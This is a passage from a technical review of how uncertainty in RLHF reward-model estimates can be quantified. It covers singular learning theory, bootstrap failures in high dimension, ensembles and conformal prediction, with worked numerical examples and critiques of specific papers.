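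| 5 | 1.2 | 2.6 to 7.4 |
| 10 | 15 | −19 to 39 |

The last interval allows the first answer to be much worse, although every judge preferred it.

In practice, developers usually stop long before this, most often after a single pass over the data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists several recent projects that did well with two or more passes, and reports training 120 reward models for one, two or three passes. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses one pass over about 700,000 pairs in batches of 256, or roughly 2,700 updates. That is probably too few for the weights to grow very large, but training also ends before the gradient reaches zero. The result depends on the starting weights, the learning rate and the order of the data, and is not a maximum likelihood estimate.

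Single-pass training does have a limit theorem. In a regular model, the average of the weights over the training steps is asymptotically normal, with the same variance as the maximum likelihood estimate. But this theorem also requires an invertible information matrix, so it does not answer the second objection.

### Singular models and the learning coefficient

A model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix is invertible at every parameter value. Otherwise it is singular. Singularity is a property of the model, so more data would not remove it.

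Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a large network, freezes a weight matrix and adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, which are the only part that training changes. The parameters are redundant, since doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves the product unchanged. Such redundancy is harmless if the equivalent settings form a smooth surface of constant dimension, because one can then drop the redundant directions and return to a regular model. Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, point out that this fails for LoRA as a whole, because the surface changes dimension with the rank of $BA$. If $B$ is zero, for example, $A$ can be anything without changing the product.

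Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how much room such redundancy leaves. Let $K(\theta)$ be the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model. For small $\varepsilon$, the volume of weight settings with $K(\theta)\le\varepsilon$ is approximately

$$c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient and $m$ is its multiplicity. In a regular model with $p$ parameters, the region is an ellipsoid whose radii shrink like $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=p/2$ and $m=1$. Redundancy makes the region larger and $\lambda$ smaller.

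Watanabe's theorem concerns Bayesian learning, which averages over all weights instead of choosing one setting. The negative log of the probability that the model and its prior assign to the data is

$$nS_n + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1),$$

where $S_n$ is the average negative log-probability of the data under the truth. The expected error of the Bayesian prediction is $\lambda/n$ to leading order. Both formulas hold for regular models with $p/2$ in place of $\lambda$.

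For one layer with LoRA, Ferry and colleagues give an explicit formula for $\lambda$, assuming that the rest of the network responds linearly and that every change to the layer is detectable from the data. A rank-16 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 parameters. Their formula gives $\lambda=65{,}408$, just under half the parameter count, if the true update has rank 16, and 32,736 if the true update is zero. The effective number of parameters therefore depends on the unknown true update, which never happens in a regular model.

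Susan Wei, Daniel Murfet and co-authors argued in 2022 that this theory is relevant to deep learning. Their argument applies most clearly to a network with more hidden units than the true reward needs. A spare unit must contribute nothing, which it can do with an output weight of zero, whatever its input weights are. The information matrix then has no inverse at the parameters that represent the true reward. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) likewise treats neural networks as singular.

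Maximum likelihood still has a limit in singular models, but it differs from the classical one. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau et al., 2025) cites Watanabe's result that $n$ times the divergence of the fitted model from the truth converges to a random variable, the maximum of a Gaussian process over the set of weights. The typical error in the preference probabilities still shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, but it doesn't generally follow a bell curve that could be used to build a confidence interval. The theorem also assumes that the weights are bounded, the model is correct, and the network stays fixed as the amount of data grows. In practice, developers don't compute the maximum likelihood estimate or the Bayesian average. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

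### Two rewards whose true value is zero

Singular weights do not always make the reward singular. Two small models show the difference. In both, judges compare an answer that has a single feature $x$ with a reference answer whose reward is fixed at zero. The true reward is zero for every $x$, so judges choose each answer with probability 1/2.

Let the first model be $r(x)=a\,b\,x$, the smallest possible case of LoRA. The gradient with respect to $(a,b)$ is $(bx,\,ax)$. At any true setting, where $ab=0$, the information matrix is

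$$I(a,b)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}{4}\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 0\\ 0 & a^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

When the true reward is zero, the Fisher information matrix for $a$ and $b$ has no inverse, and at $a=b=0$ it is the zero matrix, so the classical variance of $a$ and $b$ does not exist. But the likelihood depends on the two weights only through $c=ab$, which can be any real number. Estimating $c$ is ordinary logistic regression with one coefficient, so $\hat c$ is asymptotically normal with standard error $2/\sqrt{n\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]}$. With 1,000 comparisons and $\mathbb{E}[x^2]=1$, the standard error is 0.063. The likelihood-ratio test of a zero reward has its usual chi-square limit with one degree of freedom, and the interval for the reward at any $x$ is valid.

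Now let $r(x)=a\tanh(bx)$, a network with one hidden unit. If we fix $b$, this is again logistic regression with one coefficient. Write $t_i=1$ if the judge prefers the answer and 0 otherwise. For large $n$, the likelihood-ratio statistic is approximately $Z(b)^2$, where

$$Z(b)=\frac{\sum_i (t_i-\tfrac12)\tanh(bx_i)}{\sqrt{\tfrac14\sum_i\tanh^2(bx_i)}}$$

is approximately standard normal. But the fit also chooses $b$, so the statistic is the maximum of $Z(b)^2$ over all $b$. For small $b$ the curve is nearly a straight line, and for large $b$ it is nearly a step. If $x$ is normally distributed, the values of $Z$ for the line and the step have a correlation of 0.80. Choosing the better of these two alone raises the false rejection rate of a nominal 5% test to about 8%. Choosing among all $b$ raises it further, to at most about 10%. The estimated reward has no normal limit either, because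 its shape depends on which $b$ happened to fit the noise best. A hidden unit with thousands of inputs has many more shapes to choose from.

The rewards $cx$ form a straight line in the space of functions, so a single regular parameter can describe them. The rewards $a\tanh(bx)$ form a fan of lines that meet at zero, one line for each $b$, and no change of parameters turns a fan into a line. The learning coefficient does not distinguish the two cases. With bounded weights, $K$ is comparable to $a^2b^2$ in both models, so both have $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $m=2$, but only the first has valid classical intervals for the reward.

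The problem with the second model also disappears if the true reward is clearly different from zero. Then only $(a,b)$ and $(-a,-b)$ give the true reward, the information matrix is invertible at both, and the classical theorem applies in large samples. A weaker signal requires a larger sample. With $a=0.1$, $b=1$ and normally distributed $x$, the standard error of $a$ is as large as $a$ at about 1,000 comparisons even if $b$ is known, so applying the theorem requires many more.

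### Fine-tuning as a linear model

Those who defend the classical approach reply that a reward model starts from a trained language model and may not move far. If the weights change little, then

$$r_\theta(x,y)\approx r_{\theta_0}(x,y)+\nabla r_{\theta_0}(x,y)^\top(\theta-\theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting point. The gradients $\nabla r_{\theta_0}$ do not depend on the comparisons, so they act as billions of frozen features. This approximation underlies the theory of the neural tangent kernel, the matrix of inner products between such gradients. Ferry and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Malladi and co-authors, which found that the approximation describes prompt-based fine-tuning of language models well.

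If the approximation holds, the possible rewards form a linear space and the singularities no longer matter for the reward. But a linear model with far more features than comparisons can usually rank every training pair correctly, so the likelihood still has no maximum. Early stopping or a penalty then determines the estimate, and penalties cause bias in high dimension. The approximation therefore resolves the second objection, about singularities, but not the first, that the likelihood has no maximum.

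The linear approximation also fits reward models less well than prompt-based fine-tuning, which poses the new task as word prediction and can keep the original output layer. A reward model gets a new head, often with random weights. Training changes both the head and the hidden states in its score $w^\top\phi_\beta$, just as both factors change in the model $abx$. The linear approximation includes the effect of changing each one alone but drops the product of the two changes. If the change in the head is as large as the starting head $w_0$, the dropped term can be as large as the effect of changing the hidden states alone. A developer could reduce this error by fitting the head to frozen features before training the other weights. With LoRA, the reward can be linear in the product $BA$ but not jointly linear in $A$ and $B$, so the model stays singular even if the network responds linearly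 to the weight update.

### Intrinsic dimension

Another reply is that fine-tuning may need very few directions. Experiments on intrinsic dimension restrict training to a flat subspace of the weights. They set

$$\theta=\theta_0+Pz,$$

where $P$ is a fixed matrix, usually random, and train only the short vector $z$. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest length of $z$ that solves the task to a chosen accuracy. Urdshals and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Aghajanyan and co-authors for RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters. On one fine-tuning task, 200 parameters were enough for 90% of the full model's performance.

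If 200 directions were enough for a reward model with the 74,508 comparisons that Wang and colleagues use, the counts would look classical. The dimension ratio would be 0.003, $p^2/n$ would be 0.5 and $p^{3/2}/n$ would be 0.04. However, the experiment shows only that a good solution exists in a small subspace. Ordinary training does not stay in that subspace, so label noise can still move the reward in other directions. The missing 10% of performance also matters, because an interval requires an approximation error well below its standard error. The argument would be much stronger if a developer trained only $z$.

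### Measurements in language models

Exact learning coefficients are known only for small or special models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) treats models with two parameters, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds for networks with three layers. For language models, researchers estimate a local version of $\lambda$ by randomly sampling weights near the trained ones, favoring those with low loss, and multiplying the average increase in loss by a constant.

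Urdshals and colleagues did this for Pythia, a family of open language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Over much of training, the estimates rose linearly with the number of distinct values each weight needed to keep rounding from reducing accuracy too much ($R^2=0.98$). The estimates can therefore rank different stages of training. However, they are only in the hundreds, which the team calls unrealistic. The constant in these runs was 30, so an estimate of 100 means that the random weights raised the loss by 3.3 nats per word fragment. Such weights give the correct fragment about 1/27 of the probability that the trained weights do (in the geometric mean), so they no longer describe the neighbourhood of a working model.

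Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) confirm in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that the usual samplers move each weight by several times its typical size. They instead changed one of Pythia-1B's 144 components at a time, and allowed only changes that preserve the model's predictions on a bracket-matching task. When they moved the weights by about 2.5% of their typical size, the average loss matched the quadratic formula from the Fisher information to within 0.04%. The higher-order terms, where a singularity would appear, were almost absent.

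This supports the idea that networks are locally regular, but it does not give a parameter count for the corrected formulas. Within the quadratic approximation, the estimated coefficient is half the effective degrees of freedom from the ridge formula, so it depends on the penalty, or equivalently on how flat a direction must be to be ignored. Ji and colleagues found no gap between steep and flat directions. Over the upper part of the range they studied, lowering the cut-off by a factor of 100 raised the number of directions counted about 16-fold, with no sign of levelling off.

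A quadratic loss close to the trained weights also does not by itself establish a classical limit, because the quadratic region has to be at least as wide as the sampling error of the weights. In the model $a\tanh(bx)$, the loss is quadratic in a small enough neighbourhood of almost any fitted value, yet the likelihood-ratio test fails. Ji and colleagues studied a language model on one synthetic task, so their result does not show whether reward training stays within a wide enough quadratic region.

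The closest test on an actual reward model comes from Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They sampled network weights near the trained ones and used the covariances between losses to predict how giving each comparison more or less weight would change the model. They then reweighted the comparisons to reduce the model's preference for long, heavily formatted answers, and retrained it. Accuracy on test pairs where style favours the wrong answer rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, so a linear prediction got the direction of the change right even for a large change to the data. But it missed some of the consequences. Where style favours the right answer, accuracy on harmless requests that a model should answer fell by 44 percentage points.

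### Experiments that could decide the question

One could test the linear approximation by training a reward model and its linear version on the same comparisons, then comparing their reward differences on new pairs of answers. The gap between those differences would have to be small compared with the standard error. Similar accuracy would not be enough, because two models can rank most pairs alike and still assign different rewards.

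A second experiment would test the limit directly. It would treat a trained reward model as the truth, draw artificial choices from its preference probabilities, and retrain a few hundred times with the same starting weights and data order, so that only the labels vary. If the linear view is right, the estimated reward difference for a given pair should follow a normal distribution with the variance calculated from the gradients at the starting point, and four times the data should halve its standard deviation, provided the early-stopping rule is adjusted to the sample size. A lopsided distribution, or one whose shape depends on the true reward, would be evidence for the singular view. The experiment should include answers with equal true rewards, since the likelihood-ratio test for $a\tanh(bx)$ fails when the true reward is zero. It would also measure the bias from early stopping, which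 under either view can't be calculated from the Fisher information alone.

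## The view that uncertainty should be measured by resampling, ensembles or held-out labels

A fifth group of researchers replaces the formulas with computation. Some refit the reward model many times and measure how much its scores change. Others compare its scores with human labels held out of training. Neither method needs a Fisher information matrix or a maximum of the likelihood, so developers can apply both to a network that stopped training early. But each method detects only some kinds of error.

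### The bootstrap with few parameters

If we knew the true distribution of comparisons, we could draw thousands of datasets from it, fit a model to each and look at the spread of the estimates. The bootstrap does this with an estimated distribution in place of the true one.

The pairs bootstrap draws $n$ comparisons at random, with replacement, from the $n$ collected, so some appear several times and others not at all. One refits the model to each of a few hundred such resampled datasets and uses the standard deviation of the estimates as the standard error. With the 100 judges of whom 70 preferred the first answer, each resampled dataset has 100 votes, each with a 70% chance of favouring that answer. The resulting log odds have a standard deviation of about 0.22, the same as the standard error from the Fisher information.

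The residual bootstrap, which is meant for numerical outcomes such as ratings, keeps the features fixed and changes only the outcomes. After fitting the model, it adds randomly chosen residuals to the fitted values and refits. A comparison has only two possible outcomes, so the usual counterpart in preference data is the parametric bootstrap, which draws a new choice for every pair from the fitted preference probabilities. Unlike the pairs bootstrap, it relies on the preference model being correct.

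*An Adaptively Resized Parametric Bootstrap for Inference in High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Zhao and Candès, 2022) gives two conditions under which the bootstrap works. The estimated distribution must approach the true one, and the distribution of the estimate must change smoothly with the distribution of the data. The first condition normally holds if the number of parameters $p$ is fixed. A linear fit absorbs a share $p/n$ of the noise, so its residuals have variance $\sigma^2(1-p/n)$ instead of $\sigma^2$, but the difference vanishes as the sample size $n$ grows.

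The smoothness condition can fail for singular models such as $a\tanh(bx)$, whose estimated reward has a normal limit only if the true reward is not zero. If the true reward is zero, the parametric bootstrap still draws its data from a fitted reward slightly different from zero, for which the limit would be normal.

### The bootstrap in linear regression with many parameters

El Karoui and Purdom (2015), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, test both versions on linear regression, with 500 observations and 1,000 simulations per setting. They check only whether the method gives a valid interval for one coefficient, which they consider a minimum requirement.

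The residual bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow, mostly because the residuals vary less than the true errors. At a dimension ratio of 0.3, nominal 95% intervals miss the true value 10 to 15% of the time, and at 0.5 they miss it about 20% of the time. At a ratio of 0.5, the residuals have half the variance of the true errors, and a normal interval based on half the true variance would miss 17% of the time. For least squares, dividing each residual by $\sqrt{1-h_i}$, where $h_i$ is the observation's influence on its own fitted value, corrects the intervals. The analogous rescaling for other losses brought no improvement in high dimension.

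The pairs bootstrap, by contrast, gives intervals that are too wide. At a ratio of 0.1, they are up to 15% too wide for some distributions of the features. At 0.5, they are 1.8 times the correct width for normal features, and up to 3.5 times for features whose overall length varies a lot between observations. Intervals this wide almost always contain the true value, but tests based on them rarely detect an effect.

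A resampled dataset contains only about 63% of the original observations, and duplicates fill the rest. A parameter-to-observation ratio of 0.5 therefore becomes an effective ratio of 0.79. If the original ratio exceeds 0.63, the resampled data contain fewer distinct observations than parameters, so the least-squares fit is no longer unique.

El Karoui and Purdom also calculate the size of the effect for least squares with normal features. Let $w$ be the number of times an observation appears in a resampled dataset, which is approximately a Poisson variable with mean 1. The expected bootstrap variance, divided by the true variance, tends to

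$$\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}\left[\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa-\mathbb{E}\big[(1+cw)^{-2}\big]}-\frac{1}{1-\kappa}\right], \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1+cw}\right]=1-\kappa,$$

where the equation on the right determines $c$. For small ratios this is about $1+3\kappa^2$. At 0.06, the ratio in the PRISM application, the pairs bootstrap would overstate the variance by only 1%, if the problem were linear regression with normal features.

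The jackknife, which leaves out one observation at a time, overstates the variance by a factor of $1/(1-\kappa)$ in the same setting. Making the weights $w$ less variable can correct the pairs bootstrap, but the right amount depends on the distribution of the features. At a ratio of 0.5, setting the adjustment to 0.95 instead of the correct 0.92 overstates the variance by about 30%.

### The bootstrap in logistic regression

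The bootstrap has a worse problem in logistic regression, the method suited to preference data. High dimension biases the estimates and widens their distribution. Zhao and Candès show that both bootstraps exaggerate the bias.

The pairs bootstrap raises the effective ratio of features to comparisons, which further inflates the fitted reward differences. The parametric bootstrap keeps the ratio but simulates choices from an already inflated reward. At a ratio of 0.1 and a signal variance of 5, the original fit multiplies reward differences by 1.168 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.06. The fitted differences then have a variance of $1.168^2\times5+1.06^2=7.9$, so the simulated choices are less random than the real ones. On average, a true reward difference of 2 becomes 2.3 in the original fit and at least 2.7 in the refits.

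Zhao and Candès simulate 4,000 observations with 400 features, of which 50 matter. The features follow a heavy-tailed t-distribution, so some observations have much longer feature vectors than others. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contain the true coefficient, for one nonzero coefficient and on average over all 400.

| Method | One nonzero coefficient | All coefficients |
|---|---|---|
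| Classical formula | 87.3% | 92.5% |
| High-dimensional formula | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Parametric bootstrap | 71.1% | 90.8% |
| Pairs bootstrap | 76.3% | 93.3% |
| Resized bootstrap | 94.2% | 94.7% |

For the coefficient that matters, both standard bootstraps do worse than the classical formula they are supposed to improve on. The average over all 400 coefficients hides this, because 350 of the true coefficients are zero and multiplying zero by an inflation factor leaves it at zero.

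The resized bootstrap is Zhao and Candès's own method. It shrinks the fitted coefficients before simulating from them:

1. Estimate how much the fitted reward differences would vary on new pairs, using an approximation to leaving out each observation in turn.
2. Multiply the fitted coefficients by several factors between 0 and 1. For each factor, simulate choices, refit, and measure the variation of the new fit.
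3. Choose the factor at which the simulated variation matches the real one.
4. Simulate many datasets from the shrunken coefficients, refit each, and read off the inflation factor and the standard deviation.
5. Correct the original estimate and its interval with these two numbers.

The resized bootstrap would suit frozen features from text because it reuses the actual features instead of assuming that they are normal. Its advantage over the high-dimensional formula is larger in a simulation with 400 observations and 40 very skewed features, where it covers a coefficient 95.7% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the formula. The bootstrap assumes that the logistic model is correct, and Zhao and Candès expect it to be inaccurate for very large coefficients.

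Resampling can also leave too few distinct comparisons for the estimate to exist. The pairs bootstrap discards 37% of the distinct comparisons, so a linear head with 2,048 features needs at least about 6,500 comparisons instead of 4,096.

### More parameters than comparisons

*Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression* (Clarté, Vandenbroucque et al., 2024) calculates how resampling performs for ridge-penalized linear and logistic regression, assuming normal features and a correct model. When there are fewer observations than parameters, as in a fully trained reward model, none of the methods it studies estimates the variance consistently, even with the best penalty.

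The failure is clearest with the residual bootstrap. An almost unpenalized linear fit with more parameters than observations passes through every data point. Its residuals are zero, so the artificial datasets are identical to the original and the estimated uncertainty is zero. A reward model can also come close to fitting its data perfectly. If it ranks 30,000 training pairs correctly, each by a reward difference of 10, the fitted preference probabilities are 99.995%, and a parametric bootstrap would change only one or two of the 30,000 labels.

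A suitable penalty reduces the problem considerably, but it introduces bias, which the pairs bootstrap estimates poorly. In ridge regression, as data accumulate, the true squared bias shrinks like $\kappa^2$, while the pairs bootstrap's estimate of it shrinks like $\kappa^4$. The jackknife and subsampling (refitting on random subsets drawn without replacement) estimate it better. For variance, the pairs bootstrap converges fastest of the three.

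Clarté and colleagues study models that are linear in fixed features, and no comparable theory exists for networks that learn their features. Their result still removes the main reason to trust the bootstrap in this setting, its record in problems with few parameters. The bootstrap also requires a few hundred refits, which take little compute for a linear head but a great deal for a large reward model that must be retrained each time.

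### Ensembles and the errors they share

Developers usually settle for an ensemble of a few models. *RewardUQ* lists how these models may differ, which includes their random seeds, resampled training data, linear or multilayer heads, LoRA adapters, and the hidden units that dropout switches off. The average of their scores serves as the reward, and the standard deviation serves as the uncertainty.

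The level of the rewards is arbitrary, so disagreement between ensemble members is meaningful only for reward differences. If one member scores two answers 3 and 2 and another scores them 7 and 6, their scores differ by 4 on each answer, but both score the first answer 1 point higher than the second.

To see what the disagreement measures, write the error of member $k$ in some reward difference as

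$$\hat\Delta_k-\Delta = B + D + T_k.$$

Here $D$ is sampling noise, which depends on which comparisons entered the dataset. $T_k$ is training randomness, which depends on the member's starting weights and data order. $B$ is shared bias, which would remain after averaging over all datasets and seeds. It can come from features that all members inherit from one pretrained model, from stopping early, or from a wrong preference model.

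If all members train on the same data, they share the same $B$ and $D$, so their spread reflects only $T_k$. Training each member on resampled data adds variation that approximates the variation in $D$, as accurately as the bootstrap works in that setting, but $B$ remains the same for every member.

Suppose ten heads share an error of 1.0 and also have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. Their spread is 0.3, but the typical error of one head is $\sqrt{1.0^2+0.3^2}=1.04$. An interval of $\pm1.96\times0.3$ around one head's estimate contains the truth about 8% of the time. Averaging the ten heads reduces the independent part of the error to 0.09 but leaves a total error of about 1.0. The same interval around the average almost never contains the truth, even though the average is a slightly better estimate.

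Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, ran an early test of ensembles on OpenAI's summarization comparisons. They started every ensemble member from the same pretrained language model with a newly randomized last layer, then trained the whole network. To vary the data, they gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability, separately for each member.

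The ensemble was first used to choose which comparisons to label. From each set of 16 random candidates, the one on which the members' predictions differed most was labeled, until there were 4,096 labels. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human data, treated it as the truth, and drew artificial labels from its preference probabilities. This let them measure the ensemble's error on every pair. The rank correlation between disagreement and error rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Resampling the data made no significant difference. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated, meaning that people agreed with about 70% of the choices it gave a 70% probability.

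This correlation does not measure coverage. If every pair had the same standard error, the correlation would be zero even for perfect error bars, because there would be no differences in uncertainty to predict. The failed labelling experiment is stronger evidence that the disagreement carried little useful information. The artificial truth also made the test easier in one respect, since it was itself a reward model and may have shared some of the ensemble's biases.

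Gleave and Irving suspect that ensemble members are too similar because they start from one pretrained model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) supports this explanation. It finds that ensembles whose members were pretrained separately are more diverse and generalize better, although their members still share many of the errors that a language model learns to exploit. Separate pretraining therefore exposes some of the shared bias as disagreement between members, but few developers can afford it.

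### Separating training noise from data noise

Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, use a similar division into approximation error, data variability and procedural variability, their name for training randomness. They show that averaging $m$ networks trained on the same data gives a variance of

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat h_\infty)+\frac1m\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat h\mid \text{data})\big],$$

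where $\hat h$ is a single trained network and $\hat h_\infty$ the average of infinitely many. A larger ensemble shrinks only the second term.

They then remove that term with just one additional network. Their method assumes a network so wide that the neural tangent kernel approximation holds. Let $s$ be the output of the untrained network, $K$ the kernel, $X$ the training inputs, $Y$ their labels and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The trained network is then

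$$\hat h(x)=s(x)+K(x,X)\,\big[K(X,X)+\lambda nI\big]^{-1}\big(Y-s(X)\big).$$

If a second network is trained from the same starting weights with all labels set to zero, its output is the same expression with $Y=0$. Subtracting this from the first network's output cancels every term that contains $s$, and what remains depends only on the data.

To measure data variability, one can split the data in half, apply this correction in each half, and compare the results, which takes four training runs. If the halves give 1.0 and 1.2, the 95% interval is $1.1\pm12.7\times0.1$, or about −0.2 to 2.4. The multiplier is 12.7 instead of 1.96 because a variance estimated from only two results is very imprecise. With five batches instead of two, it falls to 2.8.

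In simulations with 2 to 16 inputs and 128 to 1,024 observations, nominal 95% intervals from such batches contained the true value in 95 to 99% of 100 repetitions. Intervals from a version based on resampling contained it in 97 to 100%, and intervals from dropout in 86 to 99%.

Reward models differ from these simulations in ways that affect the proof. Huang and colleagues use squared-error loss, which makes the fitted function linear in the labels. The logistic loss used for reward models does not, so subtracting a second network no longer exactly cancels the effect of the starting weights. Huang and colleagues also treat approximation error as negligible because a sufficiently wide network can represent almost any function. But a reward model fine-tuned for one pass over the data may stay far from the best function it could represent. Both of its networks would start from the same pretrained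 weights, and the resulting bias would remain after the subtraction.

### Conformal prediction

Comparing the model's predictions with held-out labels reveals bias that the ensemble members share. Split conformal prediction uses this comparison to construct an interval with a coverage guarantee that holds for any network, regardless of how many weights it has.

Suppose people rate single answers on a numerical scale and a trained model predicts the ratings. A developer sets aside 999 rated answers that played no part in training and computes the absolute error of each prediction. For a 95% interval, the rule is to take the error with rank

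$$\lceil 0.95\times(999+1)\rceil = 950$$

in increasing order. If the 950th smallest error is 1.4, the interval for a new rating is the prediction plus or minus 1.4.

The proof assumes only that the 999 calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The interval contains the new rating if that rank is at most 950, which has a probability of 95% (or slightly more if there are ties). The guarantee holds even if the model is badly wrong, but the large errors then make the interval wide.

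In the ten-head example, suppose raters could report the true reward difference exactly. The absolute errors of a single head would then cluster around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and their 95th percentile would be about 1.5. An interval of plus or minus 1.5 would cover the true difference 95% of the time, although the ensemble's spread is only 0.3.

However, the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets and prompts. A particular calibration set of 999 may give a true coverage of 94% or 96%. Coverage of 99% on the easiest nine tenths of prompts and 59% on the hardest tenth also satisfies a 95% guarantee. The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which fails if a language model has changed so much that its answers no longer resemble the calibration answers.

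### Why a latent reward does not fit

The Bradley-Terry reward is latent, so nobody observes it. Labelers supply only choices, so a developer can't compute or sort the errors in predicted reward differences.

Applying conformal prediction to the choices themselves is not very informative. For each pair, the method returns a set of plausible winners, which contains the first answer, the second or both. If judges prefer the first answer 70% of the time, a set with only that answer would be wrong 30% of the time, so reliable coverage for that pair requires both. The same set would be appropriate for reward differences of 0.85, 0 and −0.85.

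Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, argues that covering a noisy binary label is not a meaningful goal and that one should estimate the label's probability instead. But she proves a lower limit on the length of any interval for this probability that is valid without assumptions about the distribution. Such a limit arises because different probabilities can produce the same data. Suppose no pair of answers appears twice and 70% of the choices favour the first answer. Every pair might have a preference probability of 0.7, or judges might be unanimous about every pair, with no pattern to the 30% where they favour the second answer. An interval that is valid in both situations has to allow for probabilities of 0.7, 0 and 1, however many comparisons one collects.

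Inferring rewards from choices requires a model. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) starts with conformal sets for observed preferences and uses the Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce model to convert them into sets of compatible relative rewards. Its theorem guarantees average coverage of the latent relative rewards in finite samples.

For a single choice between two answers, a conformal set of outcomes can be turned into a valid set of reward differences, but not a narrow one. Suppose the outcome set misses at most 1% of the time. Its probability under the true rewards can then be below 80% on at most 5% of pairs, since otherwise it would miss more often. Keeping every reward difference that gives the outcome set a probability of at least 80% therefore provides valid 95% coverage. If the outcome set contains only a win for the first answer, we keep every difference of at least $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, with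 no upper limit. If it contains both outcomes, we keep every difference. Rankings of many answers could narrow the set of reward differences, but its validity would still depend on the preference model, which conformal prediction was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Uncertainty-aware reward modelling

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by choosing an observable target. Its model predicts numerical ratings, so ordinary conformal prediction applies. The ratings are helpfulness in the HelpSteer dataset, an overall score in UltraFeedback, and the severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF.

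The network starts from an existing Llama 3 reward model and outputs several quantiles of the rating instead of a single number. The median serves as the reward. Neighbouring quantiles form bins that should each contain the same share of the probability, so the bins are narrower around ratings with higher predicted probability. For each $m$, the method finds the narrowest block of $m$ adjacent bins. A calibration example's score is the smallest $m$ whose block contains the actual rating. If the conformal rule selects a score of $\hat m$, the interval for a new answer is the narrowest block of $\hat m$ adjacent bins for that answer. The interval's width therefore varies between answers, unlike the fixed plus or minus 1.4.

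The paper proves average coverage under exchangeability, but the proof also assumes that each block contains all the smaller ones, which is not always true. With four bins of width 1, 5, 2 and 2, the narrowest single bin is the first, while the narrowest pair is the third and fourth. A rating in the first bin gets a score of 1, yet an interval with $\hat m=2$ would miss it. This should rarely happen if the distribution of ratings has a single peak and the network estimates it well. Taking the union of all blocks up to size $\hat m$ would repair the proof without those conditions.

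A further theorem guarantees approximately correct coverage for almost every individual answer, which is what a developer would want, but only if the learned quantiles converge to the true ones as the data grow. Known convergence rates for networks on text embeddings are too slow to give this assumption much support.

Pan and colleagues use the intervals to change group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to a prompt and rates each relative to the others. If $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation in the group, the standard method reinforces the answer in proportion to $(r_i-\mu)/s$. In their illustration, a helpful answer has a reward of 8 and a padded one a mistaken reward of 20, which lifts the group mean to 9. The helpful answer then gets a weight of −0.15 and the padded one 1.66.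 The new method converts the width of each interval into a noise variance $v_i$ and subtracts the average noise from $s^2$ to estimate the variance $g$ of the real differences in quality. It then uses

$$\frac{g}{g+v_i}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sqrt g},$$

so an answer with a very wide interval has little influence on training.

The conversion from width to noise appears to contain an error. For a normal distribution, the full width of an interval is twice the normal quantile times the standard deviation, but the formula divides the width by the quantile instead of by twice the quantile. This doubles the estimated standard deviation and quadruples $v_i$. In groups where the average noise then exceeds $s^2$, the method sets $g$ to almost zero and the group hardly contributes to training.

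The width also reflects how much individual ratings vary, which is different from error in the reward. People may disagree about an answer even when the model predicts their average rating accurately. If ratings of similar answers have a standard deviation of 1, a 95% interval for the next rating is about 3.9 wide, but with 400 such ratings, a 95% interval for the average is only about 0.2 wide. Down-weighting answers by the wider interval therefore penalizes controversial answers as well as those whose reward is poorly estimated.

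In the experiments, every method ranks the test answers by its own uncertainty estimate and keeps the more certain half. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain within that half.

| Dataset | Random half | Best competing method | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

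The intervals evidently help identify answers whose ratings are easy to predict, and they do so slightly better than the alternatives. But intervals can rank answers well and still be far too narrow. Pan and colleagues set the level at 90% but do not report how many test ratings fall inside the intervals, which a simple count would show. The abstract also says the method reduces reward hacking (gaining reward without getting better) and produces better-aligned chatbots, but the paper contains no reinforcement learning runs and leaves broader tests of that stage to future work.

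## What the estimate converges to when the preference model is wrong

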